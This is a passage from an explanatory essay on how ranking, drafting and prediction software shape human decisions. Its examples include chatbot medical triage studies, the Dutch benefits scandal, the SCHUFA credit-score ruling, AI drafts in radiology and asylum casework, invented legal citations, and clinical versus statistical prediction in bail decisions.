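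Many people could be affected. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, or about one in eight of all American adults.

Researchers count two kinds of error: under-triage, where the advice is less urgent than the case needs, and over-triage, where it is more urgent. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 written cases in 16 versions each, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%), the tool under-triaged, advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to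 an emergency department.

Those 64 responses covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies, the tool made no such error. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the errors came in more complicated cases with an element of time. The study therefore found a serious weakness in judging illnesses that get worse over hours, but 51.6% is not an estimate of the share of all emergencies the tool misses.

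An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold. The prompt did require a single letter from A to D and ruled out clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this matters by giving the same four emergency cases to six other models. The models under-triaged in 17% of responses with the original prompt. With a patient-style message, they under-triaged in 50% of responses when they answered in ordinary prose and 21% when they had to choose a letter.

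That result only partly helps OpenAI, because free conversation looked worse here. Much of the difference came from scoring, though. Every prose answer counted as under-triage had told the patient to get care the same day, which falls between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours" on the four-point scale. The researchers could not repeat the original test because they did not have access to ChatGPT Health.

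Other evaluations from 2026 mostly found fewer missed emergencies and a great deal of over-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used psychiatric cases. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) used real requests for advice from an online community. The rates in the table come from different cases and definitions, so they show a range but can't be used to rank the systems.

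| Evaluation | Systems | Emergencies under-triaged | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 51.6% (two illnesses) | 64.8% of cases suitable for home care |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | 5.5% | About 61% of non-emergencies |
| Hua and colleagues | 11 models, briefly instructed to be safe | 9.8% to 56.9% of urgent cases | 14.6% to 68.3% advised to seek care unnecessarily or too soon |
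| Kopka and colleagues | 22 ChatGPT models | 0% to 15% (two cases) | At least 52% of cases suitable for home care |

CARE-Bench shows the trade-off between the two errors. GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases (9.8%) but recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases that did not need it, or did not need it yet. Gemini Pro did so in 14.6% of those cases but missed 37.3% of the urgent ones. Overall accuracy can hide this trade-off. Kopka and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times and found that taking the least urgent of the ten answers raised accuracy by four percentage points. Only two of their 45 cases were emergencies, so a rule that always leans towards staying at home scores well on average.

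A nurse who hears "I feel dizzy" would ask a question before giving advice. When asking a question first was the right response in CARE-Bench, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with the safety instruction. Some models released since these tests may do better, although Kopka and colleagues found no overall improvement from one ChatGPT release to the next.

AI triage looks more promising for the narrower task of determining early whether a case is an emergency. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that assign a probability to each level of urgency. The best got only 72.1% of synthetic cases right. But with a 5% error margin, the best model could do this narrower task for about half of users, and the other half would continue with the normal questions.

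### When a high rank creates suspicion

People generally want to be near the top of the list in medicine but not in a fraud investigation, where the errors that matter most are among the people the software picks out.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials reviewed those with the highest risk scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the model treated lacking Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials received no explanation for a high score. An official in that position knows only that a family scored high, and has to look for the reason. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution starts to look like evidence, although many low-scoring families may have made the same mistake and nobody checked them.

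The authority stopped payments and demanded repayment of whole years of benefit, which left some families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The wider scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents and led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. Later that year, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing, including the use of nationality in the scoring. The model was only part of the cause, because officials and courts also read the law as requiring full repayment after minor errors, and fraud teams pursued some families the model had not scored. A better model would have spared some parents, though probably fewer than a more lenient rule on small mistakes.

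In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published much graver claims about Israeli target lists in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's investigation was based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point had marked as many as 37,000. They said the army approved wide use of the list after a manual check of a sample found it about 90% accurate. If that figure held for the entire list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Some officers said they spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

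The Israeli army rejected this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. In both accounts, a person approved each strike, but the accounts differ on what that person did. Records of how long the checks took and how many names analysts rejected could settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published them.

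### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar question about credit scores in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells this score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan after a poor score asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

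EU data protection law applies extra safeguards to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with poor scores.

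The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but it would owe her no explanation under those rules. Treating the score as a decision makes the company that can explain it responsible for doing so. The judgment did not ban credit scoring, and it left the German court to determine whether national law provided a valid exception.

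This test depends on how people use a score, not on what its producer calls it. Applying it therefore partly means counting how many applicants with poor scores still get the loan. The Court did not set a percentage, and agreement alone can't prove strong reliance, because a lender who studied every file carefully might still agree with an accurate score most of the time. It would help to know how often lenders depart from the score when the file contains something the score left out. The housing queue is a simpler case, because nobody makes a later decision about the 900. It is less clear whether a rank that only delays someone would count, and that probably depends on how the delay affects them.

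### When a ranking is still only a ranking

Institutions often say that their software only prioritises cases. Whether this is true depends on facts about the queue that an outsider could check.

For a ranking not to amount to a final decision, staff must eventually get to every case, which is impossible if 1,000 arrive each week and they can handle 100. When capacity is sufficient, giving some cases priority can delay the rest only slightly. Suppose an office is busy 95% of the time, and its cases arrive at random and need similar amounts of work. In the standard mathematical model of a queue, if a fifth of the cases, spread randomly among the arrivals, get priority, they wait 94% less than they would in order of arrival. The others wait longer by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of total capacity that the priority cases use. Here p is 0.19, so the others wait about 23% longer.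 But if four-fifths of the cases have priority over the last fifth, p is 0.76 and the last fifth wait more than four times as long. A maximum waiting time, after which a case goes to the front whatever its score, prevents low-ranked cases from being put off indefinitely.

Staff also need to examine a random sample of low-ranked cases before the delay causes harm. Checking every one, as radiologists did in the AITIC trial, is more thorough but saves no work. Where a high score might make reviewers suspicious, officials can mix randomly chosen files in with the high-scoring ones and hide the scores. Reviewers then can't assume that they were given a file because something is wrong with it, but they also lose information that may be useful.

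Finally, people must be able to ask for a review. For that, they have to know about the ranking, and someone must have the time and power to change the result. A patient in a waiting room can tell the nurse that the pain is getting worse. The households in the housing queue could ask too, if the city told them that nobody had opened their request, but each review would use one of the same 100 places. Reviews can't replace the random sample, because the people who complain are often those with the most time, confidence and command of the language. Someone on a military target list can't ask for a review, so any check has to happen before the strike.

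## Does a machine's draft leave the decision with the person?

Ranking software affects which cases a person looks at, and drafting software affects what they see when they open one. The decision formally stays with the person, because they can change every word before signing. Whether they actually make it depends on how much they check, and checking uses up the time the draft was meant to save.

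Language models, programs that learn to generate text from very large amounts of it, now summarise asylum interviews for caseworkers and draft legal briefs, X-ray reports and replies to patients' messages. A drafted reply or X-ray report mostly saves typing, because the doctor still has to read the message or look at the image. But a summary saves reading, so its user may never see what it leaves out.

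### How a draft can steer a decision

Suppose an asylum applicant says on page 9 of an interview transcript that police arrested him at a protest, and on page 31 that they let him go because his uncle paid a bribe. A summary that reads "Police arrested the applicant and released him two days later" is accurate, but it leaves out the bribe. An official who reads only the summary may conclude that the police had lost interest in him, when the bribe suggests they had not.

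The order of the facts matters too, even when a summary is accurate. If it opens with two dates that don't match, the official may read the rest to judge whether the applicant is honest. If it opens with the arrest, the same official may think mainly about the danger of sending him back.

An official who doubts a statement in the summary can look it up in the transcript. But the summary omits the bribe and gives her no reason to look for it, so she would only find it by reading through the transcript.

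### When does a draft save time?

A draft saves time only if reading it, checking it against the source and fixing it take less time in total than doing the task without it. Of these three steps, checking is the one that people can skip without anyone noticing.

If a caseworker needs 50 minutes to read a transcript and 30 to write a summary, W is 80. Reading a machine's summary takes five minutes, so she saves 75 if she relies on it unchecked. To check it fully, she has to read the transcript (50 minutes), compare the two (10) and make corrections (5). With the five minutes spent reading the summary, that comes to 70, so she saves only ten minutes, 87% less than she would without checking.

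She could check only the statements in the summary. If there are 30, each linked to the right page, and each takes half a minute to check, she still saves 55 minutes. She would catch an invented arrest this way but not the missing bribe, because the summary doesn't link to facts it leaves out.

Real timings show a similar pattern. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a language model's draft. Writing an answer took 52 seconds on average, and editing a draft took 28. But the surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing. The other 110 must have taken about 21 seconds each, roughly enough to read a 60-word answer once. So nearly all the time saved came from drafts the surgeons accepted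 unchanged.

The surgeons may have been right to accept most of the drafts. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and safer than the answers written from scratch. The answers written from scratch were about 90 characters long, compared with 335 for the edited drafts, so part of the gap in ratings probably reflects how little surgeons type when they are busy.

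### Do doctors' replies move towards the draft?

One surgeon kept a draft's advice that patients could wash their hair after a week, although he would have told them to wait two weeks. He explained that the draft was "not completely wrong". One such case matters little, but it shows how a doctor can sign advice that he would not have given.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, measured this effect with six cancer specialists and 100 invented messages from patients. The specialists first answered messages in their usual way, then edited drafts by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The researchers sorted the content of all three into ten categories, such as self-care advice and instructions to come in for an examination. The content of the edited replies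 differed clearly from that of the specialists' own replies, but not detectably from that of the drafts.

The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the specialists' replies, and fewer instructions to come in. The specialists judged that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), and death in one. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or didn't make the urgency clear. A reply to a patient can therefore contain a triage decision, even if the hospital introduced the software to save typing.

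The specialists also agreed with each other more when they started from drafts. Their agreement on content rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That could be an improvement, since patients with the same symptoms should probably not get different advice depending on who is on duty. But an error in the draft could also reach every doctor's patients. Because the specialists agreed so little without drafts, a draft that changes a specialist's answer does not necessarily make it worse.

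*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared models' drafts with replies that clinicians had written without them. For 300 real messages, the drafts of three small models contained on average only 26% of what the clinicians wrote, and clinicians would have had to delete 93% of the drafts' content to match their own replies. The models were especially poor at asking patients for more information.

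These percentages overstate the editing work, because two clinicians would also write different replies, and larger models may do better. Dartmouth's announcement of the research, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), also has a stronger title than the method supports, since the researchers compared texts and did not time anyone. More importantly, the estimate assumes that clinicians edit a draft until it matches what they would have written, which Chen's specialists and Sharma's surgeons did not do. If most clinicians behave like them, drafts will take less time to edit than Seegmiller and colleagues' figures imply and will influence the replies more.

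In working hospitals, drafts have saved little time so far. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a hospital study, found that clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases. When they kept more than a tenth of the draft, about 86% of its words ended up in the final message. They wrote these replies faster but spent longer reading first, so the total time hardly changed. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, studied American primary care physicians before and after they gained access to drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* reports that, across the study's 10,679 replies, reading time rose, replying took as long as before, and the replies got longer.

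Unwanted drafts can cancel the time that useful ones save. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. They used 19.4% of the drafts. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per message. If a clinician spends five seconds glancing at each draft she doesn't need, four such drafts cancel that saving, and there were about four unanswered messages for every answered one. Many clinicians still feel that drafts lighten their work, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, and they could be right about the effort even if drafts save no time.

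### Radiology reports

The evidence that drafts save time is better in radiology. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed radiologists in a 12-hospital American health system who could open a machine's draft for any X-ray. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two junior radiologists reported on each of 296 patients in China, one with a draft and one without. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) was a small experiment with three readers that put one to three errors into half of the drafts.

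| Study | Material | Time without draft | Time with draft | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 23,960 X-rays | 189 seconds | 160 seconds | 16% |
| Bai and colleagues | Chest X-rays of 296 patients | 148 seconds | 121 seconds | 18% |
| Acosta and colleagues | 20 chest CT scans | 573 seconds (median) | 435 seconds (median) | 24% |

A follow-up to Huang's study found a similar gain for CT scans. Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* reports that efficiency rose by nearly a quarter in a study of 52,230 scans.

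None of the three studies in the table found that drafts made reports worse. In Huang's study, radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started from a draft, and found no difference in accuracy. In the Chinese study, experts rated the reports written with drafts slightly higher, but a senior radiologist corrected every report before anyone used it, so the ratings do not show whether patients benefited. Acosta's readers made 0.27 serious errors per report with drafts and 0.38 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

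These checks could have missed an increase in rare errors. If radiologists make a critical mistake in 1% of reports, 800 reports contain only about eight, too few to show whether drafts changed the rate. Acosta's experiment had only 30 reports with drafts, and those drafts were mostly right by design because they came from radiologists' existing reports. Four of the paper's seven authors work part-time for a company that makes radiology AI. The radiologists in Huang's study could choose when to use a draft, and may have used drafts for easier X-rays.

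Even so, there is good reason to expect less steering here than with summaries, because the radiologist has the X-ray on the screen. Huang's radiologists edited the drafts heavily. The words they added, removed or replaced came to 31% of the draft's length for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other body parts. They also needed to look for omissions. A search of the model's reports on 97,651 X-rays found 72.7% of the unexpected collapsed lungs that needed treatment, and a radiologist who only tidied the wording of such reports could have missed the rest.

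It is uncertain whether radiologists stay this careful. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study of 756 chest X-rays in which five radiologists accepted a growing share of AI drafts without revision. The researchers took this as a sign of growing confidence. Like the falling rejection rate for blood clots that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues observed, the rising acceptance rate alone cannot show whether that confidence was justified.

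### Summaries of asylum interviews

The British government has tested machine drafts in asylum casework, where reading is most of the work. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. In two eight-week phases in 2024, officials with the tool logged 334 cases and a comparison group without it logged 95. Those with the tool spent 23 minutes less on each transcript, or 32%, which implies that a review without it takes about 72 minutes.

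Technical specialists checked every summary before officials saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The 23-minute saving does not account for the specialists' time. If they spent more than 23 minutes per summary, the pilot used more staff time than it saved, and a thorough search for omissions in a 50-page transcript could easily take that long. Without the specialists, the flawed summaries would have gone to the officials. An official who spent an hour checking each summary would find a flawed one about once every 11 hours. She might understandably stop checking, even though a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution.

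The Home Office reported no effect on the quality of decisions. Its auditors found similar quality in a sample from each group, and none of the officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced them. The interviews are weak evidence, because someone who relies on a summary cannot know what it left out. The survey was also small. Six of the 26 users (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

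Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) said in the parliamentary answer *Asylum* that the tool aids casework and that officials cannot use it to decide a claim. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, which reproduces another ministerial answer, adds that the department had not yet introduced it into routine work. Critics dispute that it is only an aid. A legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law website, points out that the Home Office's AI tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of just indexing existing material. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns of further misinterpretation when applicants' first language is not English.

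Much depends on what the official already knows about the case. The Home Office describes the tool partly as a way to get reacquainted with a case. An official who conducted the interview or has already read the transcript can use the summary as a reminder, and may well notice that the bribe is missing. For an official who is new to the case, the summary is the first account of it, and the time saved is time not spent reading the applicant's own words. The published figures do not separate these two uses.

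### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers' filings are the clearest evidence that people can sign a document without checking it. Language models sometimes invent court cases, with plausible names and reference numbers, and lawyers have cited them in court. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, collects the resulting rulings. It excludes mere allegations, and with a few exceptions a court must have found or implied that a party relied on invented material.

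The list had 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,545 on 4 June 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Vaquill, a legal software company, recorded 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. This is an increase of about five cases a day since June. Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, so the count does not give an error rate. Some of the growth may come from judges who now know what to look for. Some of the people responsible were representing themselves.

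The time it takes to check cannot explain these failures, though it might explain similar ones with an asylum summary. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, so checking a brief with 30 of them takes an hour at most, far less than writing it. The people who signed were also answerable for the result, and courts have punished some of them. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. A lawyer who skips C in the earlier formula shifts the burden to other people. Another judge, Linda Kevins of New York, complained that such mistakes waste the time and money of the court and the opposing side.

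Invented cases are also the easiest mistakes for an opponent to catch, so the list is a much poorer guide to briefs that cite a real case for something it doesn't support, or leave out a case that would hurt the argument. Specialised research tools, which retrieve real documents before they generate an answer, reduce the risk but do not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which such tools still gave answers with invented or false content 17% to 33% of the time.

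### Is the draft half the decision?

Defenders of drafting can reply that people also leave things out. Chen's specialists wrote 34 words to worried cancer patients, and one of Sharma's surgeons said that when writing from scratch she always wondered what she was forgetting. A full draft includes the standard advice, and deleting a sentence is easier than remembering to write it. Pooled experiments also suggest that people gain more from AI when they create something than when they make a decision.

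Many documents both report information and make a judgement. A reply to a patient contains a judgement about urgency, and a radiology report ends with a conclusion. How much of the decision a draft takes over depends mainly on whether the person still examines the source and whether the draft already contains the answer. A radiologist who sees the X-ray alongside a drafted description still makes most of the decision, but a summary could easily settle half of it for someone who hasn't read the transcript.

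Designers can link each statement in a draft to its source passage, which makes false statements quick to find. The Home Office left these links out of its pilot to keep the software simple, and some officials said that they saved little time as a result. Designers can also leave the conclusion to the person. The five radiologists who accepted more drafts over time used a program that described findings but offered no overall impression or recommendation, so they had to supply those themselves.

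Institutions can also ask people to form a view before they open the draft. This takes little time in radiology, where the radiologist can look at the image first and note what she sees. With a 50-page transcript, forming a view means reading it, which uses up most of the time the draft would save. Forming a view first may also not be enough. The specialists in Chen's study had answered messages unaided in the first stage, and their edited replies still followed the drafts. They didn't have to compare those replies with their first answers, though, and a rule that they must explain any change might have made a difference.

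For summaries, checking a random sample of cases in full would take less time. In the invented example, a full check takes 65 minutes, so checking one case in 20 would add only about three minutes per case on average. Over 10,000 cases, with flaws in 9% of summaries, this would find about 45 bad ones, enough to show what kinds of fact the software tends to omit. It would not help applicants outside the sample, but they could read the summary in a language they understand and correct it before the official decides. The man whose uncle paid the bribe, for example, would immediately notice that the summary left it out.

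## Do experts judge single cases better than machines?

Leaving the final decision to a person makes most sense if people judge individual cases better than machines do. Psychologists began testing this in the 1940s, at first with formulas simple enough to work out by hand. The formulas usually predicted at least as well as the experts did. Much of the debate since has been about why, and about whether the comparisons were fair.

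### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical vs. Statistical Prediction*, a book on two ways of predicting what someone will do. In the clinical method, an expert considers the available information and forms an overall impression. In the statistical method, a formula or table combines the information, so the same facts always lead to the same prediction.

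One of the studies Meehl reviewed, by Theodore Sarbin, compared a formula with college counsellors at predicting students' grades at the University of Minnesota. The formula used only the student's high school rank and aptitude test score. The counsellors had both of these, as well as other test results and an interview with the student, but they predicted grades no better than the formula did. Meehl found 16 to 20 usable comparisons, depending on how strictly he counted, and the experts clearly predicted better in at most one.

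Meehl's claim was about how to combine information, not how to collect it. A formula can include an expert's impressions if the expert records them as numbers, such as a nurse's rating from 1 to 5 of how ill a patient looks. So an expert might be very good at noticing things and still be worse than a formula at combining them.

Later reviews covered far more studies. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reported that formulas equalled or outperformed experts in almost all of 136 comparisons. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in only 6% to 16%. In roughly half, there was little difference.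 When accuracy is similar, cost alone still favours the formula, because it is much cheaper to run than an expert is to employ.

The experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview. This fits Sarbin's result and casts some doubt on the idea that meeting a person is what makes human judgement valuable. Meehl allowed for exceptions in which the expert knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg, but he thought psychologists seldom knew such a fact.

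### Why do crude formulas do well?

Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, showed in the 1970s that a formula could beat experts even if no one had calculated the best weights. It was often enough to choose a few relevant facts, put them on a common scale and add them up.

One of Dawes's examples came from graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with how professors later rated the students, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of undergraduate grades, test scores and the quality of the student's previous college had a correlation of 0.48. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee, because Dawes could only follow students it had admitted. They all had fairly high ratings, which left little variation to correlate with the professors' ratings. The same problem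 arises with bail.

Dawes also described how a formula built to predict an expert's judgements often predicts the real outcome better than the expert does. The formula contains only the expert's own average weights, so its advantage must come from applying them the same way every time. An admissions officer may give grades twice as much weight as hobbies on average, but more on some days and less on others. One analysis of 682 real admissions decisions found that officers gave academic strengths more weight when the weather was cloudy.

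In their book Noise, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein (2021) call this kind of variation noise, which they define as unwanted variability in judgements of the same problem. It can occur within one person, like the officer on cloudy days, or between people. In one study they describe, 208 judges recommended sentences for 16 invented cases and unanimously chose prison in only three. In one case, the average recommendation was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15. At an insurance company, underwriters who independently priced the same customers differed by a median of 55%, about five times as much as most of the staff had expected.

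Noise is harmful even if the errors cancel out on average, because a harsh sentence for one defendant does not make up for a lenient one for another. For a single case, the average squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, where bias is how far the average judgement is from the truth and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements.

Suppose the true cost of repairing a damaged van is £2,000. An insurer's assessors estimate £2,100 on average, with a standard deviation of £300, so their average squared error is 100² + 300², or 100,000. A formula that always gives £2,200 has twice the bias but no noise, so its squared error is 40,000. The insurer could also average several assessors' estimates. If their errors were independent, averaging three estimates would match the formula's squared error, and averaging nine would halve it. Experts could therefore beat this crude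 formula, but the insurer would have to pay for more than three assessments of each van.

A consistent formula also repeats its mistakes, overcharging or overpaying on every similar van until someone corrects it, whereas an assessor's mistake affects one customer.

Formulas also do well because experts often use less information than they think. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an experiment on bail decisions. For 75.5% of the participants, the rule that best fitted their decisions used only two factors. Judges say they weigh many more. If an expert's decisions depend on two factors, a formula that uses five has a good chance of doing better.

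### The bail study

Bail hearings allow a large-scale test of expert judgement. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial, and is supposed to base the decision mainly on what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with an algorithm on about 758,000 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013.

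The algorithm estimates each defendant's chance of missing a court date. It was trained on defendants whom judges had released, using facts such as age, current charge and criminal record. The method, gradient-boosted trees, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

Comparing these estimates with judges' decisions is fair only if the judges were trying to predict the same thing. A judge passing sentence may also want to punish or deter, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction could be a good decision for another reason. Researchers call this the omitted-payoff problem. It is smaller with bail than with sentencing, because New York law allowed judges to consider only the risk of what a defendant might do if released.

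The harder problem is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge jails 50 who seem hostile and evasive in the courtroom and releases the other 50, of whom ten miss their court date. A researcher who had only the records would assume that ten of the jailed 50 would also have missed theirs. But if the judge was right about them, the real number might be 30, and an algorithm that released them would lead to many more missed court dates than the researcher predicted.

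This is the selective-labels problem, in which outcomes are available only for people whom the existing decision-makers chose to release. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the problem to data that come from the same decision system researchers want to improve. The problem also affects the housing queue described earlier, where staff learn about only the requests they open.

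Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial workaround for this problem. Cases reached New York's judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others did. The invented figures below show how this helps.

| | Defendants | Jailed | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 112 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 90 |

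In the last row, the algorithm jails the 100 people with the highest predicted risk among the 900 whom the lenient judge released. If 45 of those 100 missed court, jailing them leaves 90 missed court dates, while the strict judge jails the same number of people overall and leaves 112. Nobody has to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved, because all 900 were released and their outcomes were recorded.

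The method can test the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judges did, but not the effect of releasing people whom even the lenient judges jailed. The researchers had to make assumptions about those defendants, and they tried several to see how much the results changed.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", a study of bail decisions, estimates that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing a court date. The algorithm could make these gains while also reducing racial disparities. These estimates come from a simulation that assumes courts would follow the algorithm's recommendations.

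The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for something minor and to jail low-risk people who faced a serious charge. Judges who jailed more people took the extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than adding only the next-riskiest. As in Dawes's work, a model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges, which suggests that noise accounts for part of the gap.

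Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's in the cases where those errors occurred gave better results than judges alone. Whether replacing every decision was also better depended on how one weighs jailing people against crime.

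### A formula that did worse than the judge

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had the opposite result. It used the Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on age and roughly eight facts about criminal history. The score feeds into a recommendation of either release on a signature or cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues compared the formula with judges' decisions at hearings where a random draw determined whether the judge would see the recommendation.

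The judge's decisions in the 943 hearings without the recommendation can be compared with what the formula would have recommended. The two agreed in 659 cases, so any mistakes in those were the same. In 195 cases, the judge released someone for whom the formula would have recommended cash bail, and the records show how those people behaved. In the other 89, the judge imposed cash bail and the formula would not have recommended it, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released on a signature.

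But the unknown cases may not matter. Even if all 89 would have behaved well, which is the best case for the formula, the judge still made fewer mistakes overall if fewer than 53 of the 195 misbehaved. The published method is more refined and also uses the hearings where the judge saw the recommendation, but it too puts bounds on outcomes nobody can observe.

The formula misclassified significantly more people than the judge, both for missed court dates and for new violent crime. It usually erred by recommending cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. A language model also did worse than the judge.

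These results are compatible with the New York study. The Wisconsin formula recommended cash bail in 36% of the 943 hearings, while the judge imposed it in 25%. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm and the judges at the same jailing rate, so a difference in threshold could not affect the comparison. In Wisconsin, some of the formula's extra errors may have come from its stricter threshold. The headline error rate also treats a needless bail order and a missed court date as equally bad. A county more worried about missed court dates would judge the formula less harshly.

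The tools also differed. Kleinberg and colleagues built their algorithm from local data, while most courts use older and simpler scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose area under the curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. For breast-screening software, the figure was about 0.95 or higher for cancers detected at screening. Predicting people's behaviour is much harder than telling whether a scan shows a tumour, and a formula can beat an expert at predicting behaviour while still making many mistakes.

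### Language models and written medical cases

With a traditional formula, someone has to decide in advance which facts count and enter them as numbers. A language model can read the entire file, including unusual details that no form has a box for. That makes it a more serious rival to an expert who claims to consider the whole case.

The best-known early test is a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt the researchers had written.

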